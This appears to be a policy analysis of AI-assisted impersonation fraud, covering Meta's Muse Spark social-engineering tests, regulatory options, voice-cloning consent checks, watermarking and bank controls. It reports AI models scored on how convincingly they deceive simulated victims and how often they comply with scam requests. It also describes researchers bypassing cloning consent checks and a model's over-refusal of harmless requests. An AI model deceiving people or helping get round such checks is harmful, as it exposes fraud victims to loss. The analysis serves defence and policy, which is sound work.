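Before releasing the first Muse Spark model in April 2026, Meta had the company Charlemagne Labs analyse the economics of major kinds of scam and build a test of social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes 852 scenarios in which a model tries, by text, to persuade a sceptical simulated victim to take an action such as installing software. A second AI model scores the attacker out of 100, based on how believable and consistent it is and how long it keeps up the pretence.

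Muse Spark scored 57.3, and four open-weight models scored between 41.2 and 54.0. The best of the four, Kimi K2.5, might have scored higher if a length limit had not cut off half of its replies. Meta concluded that Muse Spark's advantage was too small to produce the jump in scale that its fraud outcome requires. Comparing it with open-weight models was sensible, because a fraudster without Muse Spark would probably use one of them.

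The conversation test covers only one ability, however, and involves no voice or face. Charlemagne Labs had found that AI could help scammers most with other parts of the work, such as hacking and researching victims. Meta acknowledges this and says it included the test to fill a gap in its coverage.

The July results are harder to interpret. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1 on a test with the same number of scenarios and the same scale, and Meta does not explain the fall in its passage on the test. A change in the test is more likely than a newer model losing nine-tenths of its ability to deceive. In the same passage, Meta promises a comparison with open-weight models because closed ones refuse too often, but the scores shown beside the passage are for three closed models. Meta could not rule out a high level of cyber risk before safeguards, but it did not give fraud a separate level there. Results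 like these show that Meta tested for the danger, but they are little use for tracking whether it is growing.

Government testers have also concentrated on text. *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, presents tests developed with law enforcement experts and based on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the tests follow a crime through several steps and vary the skill of the imagined criminal. They can show whether a model helps someone plan to impersonate a chief executive, but not whether it can imitate the executive's voice.

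UK AISI also explains that evidence from real crimes cannot easily fill the gap, because fraudsters hide what they do and reports do not always identify the models they used or how well existing defences worked.

### What to compare a model with

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing marginal risk. The analyst identifies a specific threat, assesses how much of the harm already happens without the model and how well existing defences work, and looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could adapt and states any remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this to models with downloadable weights and found that research was generally insufficient to establish their marginal risk. A developer could apply the same steps to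 a closed model.

A fair assessment of a frontier model that can copy a voice would compare fraud committed using the model with the same fraud committed by email, by a human mimic and with a downloaded voice cloner. Now that anyone can download Qwen3-TTS, another model that can copy a voice adds less risk than it would have in 2023.

If every developer counts its rivals' models in the baseline of existing tools, the baseline moves with each release, and each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, even if the models together make fraud much cheaper. Meta's revised criterion avoids this by leaving general-purpose AI out of the baseline. But it then measures what general-purpose models add as a group, and one company's safeguards can't remove what its competitors' models also contribute.

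### Why a category might save little money

Even a perfect measurement would not show that a category reduces losses. The argument that it would not has three premises:

1. A hazard category binds only the developers of covered models.
2. The fake voice or face mostly comes from models that are not covered.
3. Without help from the covered models, most of the fraud would still be possible.

If these are all true, a hazard category cannot reduce impersonation fraud much, however well a company names and measures it.

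Almost by definition, a category binds only certain developers, but good practice can spread to companies with no duty to follow it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea of frontier policies in 2023, and that twelve developers have published one, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. If the leading companies developed a good test for impersonation, others might copy that too.

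However, none of the twelve specialises in voice cloning. Cooperation against fraud has also spread without hazard categories. In March 2026, Meta signed a voluntary accord against online scams alongside Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and companies outside the AI industry, such as Levi's (Meta, 2026). Meta names no voice-cloning specialist among the signatories either. Shared norms may well influence a commercial cloning service with a reputation to protect, but they are much less likely to influence an anonymous programmer, and they provide no way to recall a cloning tool that people have already downloaded.

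There is little evidence for the claim that the fakes mostly come from models outside the rules, because investigators rarely identify the software. The cases where they have identified it fit the claim. CallFlow and the "press 1" platform both used speech from ElevenLabs, and the scam compounds' Editone app has its own cloning feature. But three products are not a representative sample, and two of them did not imitate anyone the victim knew.

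A more serious objection is that cloning is moving into general-purpose models such as GPT-Live, so covered models may soon produce many of the fakes. If these models become much better than downloadable cloners at holding a live conversation in someone else's voice, fraudsters will want to use them, and restrictions on them will matter more. But downloadable cloners would still be good enough for recorded messages. The premise is probably true now, but it could become false for live calls while remaining true for recordings.

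The claim that most fraud could continue without frontier models is the most important of the three. A language model might let a gang talk to ten thousand people, which a good cloned voice alone does not. Covered models could therefore be essential to large-scale fraud even if every fake voice came from elsewhere. Meta's scenario reflects this concern, since both of its example abilities involve doing more fraud with fewer people.

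Fraudsters need not use a frontier language model to write messages or hold conversations. CallFlow ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the open-weight models in Meta's April test were nearly as persuasive as Muse Spark. But this argument is not convincing for other parts of a fraud. Charlemagne Labs expected larger gains in tasks such as hacking and reconnaissance, where small models are more likely to fail. Most current impersonation fraud could probably continue without frontier models. Fraud that an agent conducts from the first message to the laundering may need them, but no large fraud of that kind has come to light.

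### Estimating the reduction

A simple formula shows how much a category could reduce losses:

reduction = s × b × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of losses that came from frauds that needed a covered model, b is the share of those losses that the category's safeguards block, and r is the share of the blocked losses that happen anyway because the fraudsters switch to other tools.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that impersonation fraud costs victims $100 million, s is 20%, b is 50% and r is 80%. Frauds that needed a covered model then account for $20 million, and the safeguards block $10 million of that. The fraudsters use other tools to steal $8 million of the blocked amount, so victims save $2 million:

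0.20 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02, or 2%

Perfect safeguards would only double the saving, to 4%, while cutting the share that moves to other tools from 80% to 20% would quadruple it, to 8%. A developer can improve its own safeguards but has little control over how good the alternatives are. Even with perfect safeguards and no alternatives, the saving could not exceed 20%, the share of losses that needed a covered model.

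Even 2% of all losses reported in complaints to the FBI in 2025 would be about $418 million. But no good evidence supports any particular value of s, and the share of complaints that mention AI is a poor substitute.

Meta's April results are more informative about the other two quantities. Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of the social engineering requests without the safeguards used in Meta's products, and with between 0.1% and 0.4% inside the Meta AI assistant. This suggests that a company can block nearly all such requests when people make them openly. The share blocked would be lower for real fraudsters, because they can disguise their requests, as Squire's furniture experiment showed.

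The same results suggest that many fraudsters blocked by Meta AI could switch to a model of similar ability. The four open-weight models, tested without surrounding safeguards, complied with 57.6% to 100% of the requests. Some fraudsters would not bother to switch, and others would steal less with a clumsier tool, so r is probably below 100%. It may rise over time as gangs find replacements and learn to use them.

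The formula should also count only the fraud that the category itself blocks. Meta added safeguards against social engineering without having rated the fraud risk as high, and its framework requires no specific safeguards below that level. In this case, the category identified the risk and led Meta to measure it, but the safeguards did not depend on the category.

### A lower compute threshold for voice models

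One possible fix is to lower the compute threshold for voice models alone. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, offers a precedent. It required developers to give the US government information, including safety test results, about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also included measures against the risks of synthetic media, as Sharma and colleagues note, but it had no special compute threshold for voice models.

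The biological threshold is a useful precedent because it dealt with the same difficulty. A model trained on genetic sequences may be dangerous even if it is too small and narrow to count as a frontier model. The order showed that a government can write a separate rule for models trained on one kind of data, without requiring them to be good at many tasks.

Copying the compute threshold would not work for voice cloners. ZONOS3-Mini took only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. A threshold of 10²⁰ would cover it but miss some smaller cloners. One data-centre chip running at 150 trillion operations per second, the speed the European Commission assumes in one example, would reach 10²⁰ in about eight days. A government would have to keep track of anyone who could rent a chip for that long, and most of what it found would be harmless software for transcription, music or audiobooks.

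A rule for models "trained mainly on" speech could also miss the voice cloners that are closest to frontier models. Speech training was probably less than 1% of the compute used to train Qwen3-TTS, if the text model it was built on is counted. The share would be similarly small for a general-purpose model that learned to speak late in its training.

A duty to report new voice models could still help officials name and measure the risk, since they would learn what developers were building and how well it imitated people. The duty would probably do very little to reduce fraud losses, because voice-cloning tools are already on people's computers and a fraudster doesn't need to train a new one.

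### Testing whole systems

The other fix would apply the hazard category to complete systems instead of individual models. Each part of CallFlow can seem fairly harmless when tested alone, but together the parts can make fraudulent telephone calls. A test of the assembled system is therefore much closer to how the fraud is committed.

A developer could connect its frontier model to a widely available voice cloner and have the system make simulated calls to volunteers. Meta's framework already allows for such a test. Meta says it evaluates its models with the tools available to them in the planned release, and may also examine how they could cause harm in combination with other models.

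The most informative version of the test would change one component at a time. Testers could keep the cloned voice and replace the frontier model with an open-weight one. Any fall in the number of people deceived would show what the frontier model had added. Testers could then keep the frontier model and replace the clone with an unfamiliar voice to measure how much the imitation mattered. Heiding and colleagues' survey could not separate these effects because the listeners did not know the cloned voice.

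A category for whole systems would measure the risk much better, but it would not settle who is responsible for it. The criminal who assembled CallFlow would never have submitted it for testing. The developer of the frontier model can restrict only its own component, which the criminal can replace. Developers also cannot test every combination, since ten language models, ten voice cloners and ten face swappers make a thousand possible systems. They would have to agree on a few standard systems to test and update them often.

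### The case for leaving fraud out

Many people who take fraud seriously could still reasonably oppose putting it in a frontier framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes these frameworks as extra scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, on top of policies that cover a much wider range. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise refers to "severe or extreme risks". A policy proposal from Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could make any of these worse. It does not list fraud as a separate priority.

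The best reason for this narrow focus is that some harms are too severe to learn about by experience. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first clear evidence may be a large number of deaths, so developers have to test for that ability before they release the model. Fraud happens every day, and individual cases are usually small enough for companies to learn from. A company that discovers a new scam can close the accounts involved, adjust its safeguards and watch what happens next. That approach will miss some fraud, but the mistakes rarely cause irreversible harm on the scale of a pandemic.

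Developers would also have trouble using a fraud category to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Small downloadable models can already write scam messages and keep a conversation going. If a developer set the threshold at that level, nearly every new model would exceed it, and the category would not help identify which releases needed special care. A much higher threshold would have no effect on the tools that most fraudsters use now.

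Strict safeguards would inconvenience many honest people, because requests for a polite email about an overdue invoice are common in ordinary office work, unlike requests for help with nerve agents. Even in cybersecurity, where harmful requests are often easier to recognise, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 5.7% of harmless requests in one of Meta's tests, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% for three competing models. A similar error rate for business correspondence would annoy many customers, and a fraudster could rephrase a refused request.

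A "moderate" fraud rating could also falsely reassure a bank or a journalist that a company had dealt with deepfakes, when its testers had examined only text. But building a better test would take specialists away from work on hazards that could kill people.

These are good reasons to keep impersonation fraud in general out of frontier frameworks, but they are weaker for an agent that can run thousands of frauds without supervision. Losses could mount before anyone connected the complaints, and a test of the agent's ability to manage accounts and move money might well distinguish a frontier model from a small one. Safeguards would also interfere less with legitimate use, because few honest customers need tens of thousands of fake accounts. A narrow outcome like Meta's is therefore worth keeping as a precaution against automated fraud, though it would not have covered the recorded video conference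 at Arup.

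## Controls on cloning tools, their uses and payments

Many rules and business practices apply to cloned voices regardless of the size of the model used. Some bind the company that supplies the cloning tool or the person who uses it, and others the firms that handle the victim's money. The Arup fraudsters needed both a fake CFO and 15 successful bank transfers, so a control on either could in principle have stopped them.

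### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

A company that runs a voice cloner on its own servers can ask for evidence of the speaker's consent before cloning a voice. In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of how well six companies did this. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A fraudster would similarly have a recording of the target but not the target's cooperation.

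| Product | Evidence of consent required | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | Nothing beyond the user's word stood in the way |
| Resemble AI | Speech recorded in real time | A recording played from a computer passed the check |
| Descript | A recording of a set consent statement | Harder to fake, except with a clone from another service |

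Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that the four companies relying on users' statements that they had the right to clone a voice failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It recommends a technical check of the speaker's consent, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

NBC Miami called Descript's check "somewhat effective", while IT Brew reported that it was easy to bypass. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the check's effectiveness is limited by the weakest controls a fraudster can find on other cloners. According to the technology journalist Thomas Claburn, Descript, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT required only a name and an email address to open an account.

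The test used one employee's voice, and a company can change its sign-up process in a day, so the results are weak evidence of what each product requires now. Some newer services, such as OpenAI's, are stricter and check that a consent recording matches the voice being cloned.

The Arup fraudsters used public video of the CFO. They could have passed a tick-box consent check by lying. A good consent check would probably have led them to use another program, which might have taken longer or produced a worse clone. Consent checks also do nothing to stop a fraud that uses a ready-made voice, as CallFlow's did.

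The better argument for these checks is that they stop careless and impulsive people and leave records that the police can use. Requiring customers to prove their identity would make those records more useful, though professional criminals can use stolen identities.

A rule that requires users to read out a consent statement live would exclude people who can no longer speak after an illness, even though they may have old recordings of their voice. A company could let a relative or a speech therapist vouch for them. That would take staff time and give fraudsters another person to impersonate, but there would be few enough requests for staff to examine each one properly.

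### Watermarks and downloaded models

A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise it later. In a simple version for sound, the generator uses a secret sequence w, made up of +1s and −1s in random order, with one value for each audio sample. It adds the sequence to the speech x at a low volume a:

y = x + a × w

A detector that has the sequence multiplies each sample of the sound by the matching value of w and averages the results. The average is close to a if the watermark is there and close to zero if it isn't.

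Watermark detection is more reliable on longer clips. Suppose the watermark has 1% of the strength of the speech and the audio has 24,000 samples per second. With five seconds of speech, a detector with its threshold halfway between the average scores for unmarked and marked clips would miss about 4% of marked clips and wrongly flag about 4% of unmarked ones. With a minute of speech, it would almost never be wrong. If compression on a phone or video call halved the strength of the watermark, the error rate for the five-second clip would rise to about 19%. Modern watermarks are more sophisticated, but they are still hard to detect in short or heavily compressed clips.

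A watermark can show that a particular generator made a clip, but a clip without one may still be fake, because a fraudster can use a generator that adds no mark. A missing watermark therefore doesn't give a finance employee the reason they need to trust a real call.

Users of open-weight cloners can avoid both consent checks and watermarks because they run the cloners on their own computers and can choose software that leaves both out. A developer can train a model to produce watermarked speech directly, which makes the watermark harder to remove, but can't make anyone use that model instead of an older one. Downloadable cloners were available before the Arup theft. Sharma and colleagues mention two that people commonly run on their own machines, Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS.

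### The EU's rules on synthetic media

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that generate or alter content, regardless of their training compute or general ability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the article can cover systems built for one narrow purpose, and list impersonation and fraud among the risks it is meant to reduce. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

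The table includes a separate ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Rule | Who must comply | Start date | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Mark synthetic content in a form that software can read, and make detection possible | Providers of generators | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The same |
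| Disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them | Professional users | 2 August 2026 | The same |
| Do not supply or use nudification systems | Providers and users | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The limit for large companies is the higher of the two amounts in the last column. Under Article 50, the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower amount, so a voice-cloning start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000.

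The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed some of the Act's other duties, left the August date unchanged (law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that the Commission released in June (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). The marking duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, so nobody can yet have measured its effect on fraud.

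### What the EU's rules would have done at Arup

Suppose that fraudsters repeated the Arup theft today against an office in Paris. The provider of a voice cloner or face swapper on the EU market would have to mark its output and offer a way to detect the mark, because the Commission specifically includes speech in a particular person's voice and replaced faces in the marking requirement. But the employee would have to suspect the video, record some of it and run the detector, and an employee that suspicious would probably have phoned London to check anyway.

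The company running the video conference could check for marks automatically, which would help much more. Article 50 doesn't require this, but the Commission "strongly" encourages firms that only transmit other people's content to preserve marks and help people detect them.

The fraudsters would also have to disclose the deepfake. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees. The exemption for personal use would not protect a gang, since it excludes anyone who regularly makes money from the activity. But people prepared to steal HK$200 million will not label their video, and a fine adds little deterrence when they already risk prison.

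EU rules require automated callers to identify themselves as AI, so CallFlow would break them if its developer offered it there. The duty covers only systems that interact with people directly, so it would not apply to a scam worker who asks a chatbot for a reply, reads it and sends it to the victim.

Open-weight cloners are partly covered. A complete system has to comply even if its developer gives it away under an open-source licence, but a model or other component that is not itself a system is exempt. A cloner's weights alone would therefore probably be exempt, while an application that lets users upload a recording and type a sentence would not. Many developers publish weights together with a short program that runs them, and it is unclear whether that combination counts as a system.

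Live voice and face changers may be exempt from marking if marking is technically unfeasible, nobody records the content and the audience knows it is artificial. A provider that sold such a tool for deceiving people could not properly rely on this exemption, because a fraud victim does not know the content is artificial. A provider that sold the same tool for video games would have a better case.

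Labelling could do more against fake celebrity endorsements, which fraudsters post publicly, often to reach many people. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, and marks would help them find synthetic advertisements. However, people who get used to labels may start to trust anything without one, including fakes from tools that don't mark their output.

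The rules treat people with speech disabilities fairly well. The Commission exempts assistive technology from marking when it turns a person's own words into speech, including speech in a custom voice, because it does not change the meaning of those words. Someone who speaks through a clone of their former voice therefore doesn't need to have every sentence marked. A fraudster could pretend to be using such a device, but would gain little if they already had a cloning tool that doesn't mark its output.

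### Labelling in China

China's rules go further by also placing duties on the platforms that distribute content. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears synthetic. A regulation in force since January 2023 requires services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get consent from the person they are imitating.

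A provider may supply content without the visible or audible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but must then keep a record for at least six months. This is a sensible compromise for film-makers, and the record can help investigators begin their search if the fraudster used a Chinese service under an identity that the police can trace. In the Arup case, the effect of China's rules, like that of the EU's, would have depended on which tool the fraudsters chose, and the mainland's labelling rules do not apply in Hong Kong.

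### Banning a use

The EU's nudification ban is a useful comparison because it covers any AI system that produces the forbidden material, whatever the system's size or other abilities. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the ban applies to realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

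Under the EU ban on AI nudification apps, providers can keep a general image generator on the market if it has adequate safeguards. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the ban complements the Digital Services Act, which deals with how platforms spread such content.

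Lawmakers could similarly ban systems that imitate an identifiable person's voice without consent. The ban would solve the problem of thresholds, since it would apply to both ZONOS3-Mini and a frontier model. It would also make the consent check that Consumer Reports recommends a legal requirement.

A rule against cloning voices without consent would be harder to enforce than a rule against sexual deepfakes. A provider can usually recognise a sexual image, but "please pay this invoice today" is an ordinary sentence, and the provider can't tell from the audio whether the finance director agreed to say it. The rule would therefore depend entirely on consent. A strict version could also prevent satire and historical documentaries, and many people who want their late mother's voice in a family video could not get her consent.

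NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. The article appeared only one day later, too early to show much about what enforcement will achieve. A website needs customers who can find it, and authorities can act against its advertising and payments. A cloning tool already on a fraudster's computer needs neither advertising nor payments, and a ban would not have removed it before the Arup theft.

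### American rules on calls, impersonation and likeness

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling followed calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind those calls, $6 million for displaying a false telephone number. The fine did not depend on the new ruling.

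Kramer was easy to find because he lived in the United States and admitted responsibility. A gang abroad has less to fear from a fine, and regulators may achieve more by dealing with telephone companies. Since 2023, Hong Kong has required its operators to suspend numbers that make many calls or send many messages in a short time. They had suspended about 1.59 million numbers by the end of May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Assisting victims of telecommunications and online fraud cases in claiming compensation*, but telephone fraud still surged in August and September. Neither approach would have affected the Arup fraud, in which the fraudsters made contact by email and video conference.

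The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has had a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies since April 2024. The rule makes it easier for the agency to recover money for victims and seek penalties. In February 2024, the FTC also proposed covering the impersonation of individuals, and making companies liable if they supply goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, will be used for illegal impersonation. Under this proposal, a company that advertised its cloning tool to scammers would be easy to pursue, but one with a million ordinary customers and a few criminals would have a good defence.

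The NO FAKES bill would give people the right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Sharma and colleagues' 2026 review still lists it as a bill. The version introduced in April 2025 would make suppliers liable for products designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people. The supplier of a program sold to imitate one famous singer would clearly risk liability. But a cloner that can copy anyone has many lawful uses, and its supplier could argue that it was not designed to imitate any particular person.

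The bill would also let people have unauthorised replicas taken down, which could help a celebrity whose face appears in investment advertisements. Takedowns would not help in a case like Arup's, because the fraudsters showed their video privately and the CFO had nothing to report until the money was gone.

### Checks inside the company

The simplest control is still to call the real executive on a known number. Such a call would very probably have exposed the Arup fraud before the first transfer.

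Call-backs are weak because an employee has to choose to make them, and fraudsters demand secrecy to prevent that. A company can remove that choice by having its payment system block any transfer to a new account until someone records a call-back. If the five accounts that received Arup's money were all new to the firm, this rule would have required five call-backs.

Call-backs would take a modest amount of staff time, about 167 hours a year for 1,000 new accounts at ten minutes each, and some payments would arrive late. Companies rarely publish the thefts they prevent, so the evidence for call-backs comes mostly from individual cases, and there is no good estimate of how much money call-backs save.

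A second approver helps only if that person judges the payment independently. Suppose each of two employees would wrongly approve 20% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4% of them:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If both attended the same false meeting, the figure could be close to 20%. The second person should therefore have had no contact with whoever requested the payment. A large firm like Arup can easily arrange this, but a business with one bookkeeper may have to rely on its bank.

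A compulsory delay on payments does little by itself if the victim stays convinced. The Arup employee remained convinced throughout the transfers, which went on for about a week, so holding each payment for a day would have saved money only if somebody had used the time to check. Delays are more promising against frauds that depend on panic, such as a call about a relative in custody, because the victim may speak to the real relative before the bank releases the money.

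### Stopping payments and getting them back

Unlike victims, banks can see when other people are sending money to the same suspicious account. Since May 2023, the Hong Kong police and local banks have studied the payment patterns of accounts that criminals use to collect money. When they identify a likely victim, officers contact that person and try to talk them out of sending more.

This scheme has the best published figures of any control discussed here. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025*, officers intervened in 4,060 cases that year and intercepted HK$480 million in payments. Fraud losses fell by HK$1.03 billion to about HK$8.1 billion, and the Government credits the interventions with nearly half the fall.

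That overstates the scheme's effect on the fall in losses. The amount intercepted rose by 158.4% from 2024, so the scheme must already have stopped about HK$186 million that year. Only the increase, about HK$294 million, can help explain why losses were lower in 2025 than in 2024, and it equals 29% of the fall. Even this assumes that every intercepted payment would otherwise have been lost for good. The effect is still substantial, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a fake voice.

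The scheme was eight months old when Arup lost its money. Fifteen transfers to five local accounts over a week seem like the kind of pattern it is meant to detect, but published reports of the theft mention no warning from a bank or the police. The criminals may have used accounts with no suspicious history. The same accounts might attract attention sooner today, because legislation that took effect in late 2025 lets banks share more information about suspicious personal accounts, and the platform they use is expanding from 10 banks to all 28 retail banks.

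The prompt recoveries in Xi'an and Singapore suggest that speed matters most once a payment has gone through. But police forces tend to publicise their successes, so the usual chance of getting money back is lower than these cases imply.

Banks can also demand stronger proof of identity from people who open accounts. This would make it harder to receive stolen money under a false name, but it would not stop criminals from paying real people for the use of their accounts. It would also make opening an account harder for some honest customers. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and partially sighted Americans and analysed 219 Reddit posts about identity checks for government services. They found that face scans and photographs of documents often forced people to ask others for help, which could expose private information and create new opportunities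 for fraud. The sample is small and does not cover banks, but a check that asks customers to line up their face with an outline on a screen would cause the same trouble at a bank. Offering another method, such as a visit to a branch, would help those who can travel.

### Who pays for the loss

A government can also give banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse people who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Unlike a warning to victims, this gives the receiving bank a reason to look more closely at who opens its accounts.

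The rule covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so a company the size of Arup would get nothing. Even if it qualified, the £85,000 it could receive would be less than half of one per cent of the £20 million stolen. The rule is much better suited to a pensioner who has sent her savings to someone posing as her grandson.

Hong Kong's government opposes a similar arrangement. In a reply to a legislator in June 2026, Algernon Yau, the Secretary for Commerce and Economic Development, argued that shared liability was uncommon elsewhere and that it would be hard to decide who was at fault. He also asked whether it might make the public less careful or disrupt normal business, and noted that no concrete figures showed that it worked.

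The worry about carelessness is reasonable, but it is weaker for impersonation than for an implausible investment. Few people would take less care over a call that sounds like their daughter because a bank might refund them months later. Banks may well respond by blocking or delaying more legitimate payments, and customers will bear some of the cost of refunds through higher charges. Yau's point about evidence is harder to answer. A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, while the fraudster keeps the money, so the proportion of victims who are repaid does not measure prevention. To show that the rule prevents fraud, a study would have to compare how much criminals stole before and after it, and allow for everything else that banks and telephone companies changed at the same time.
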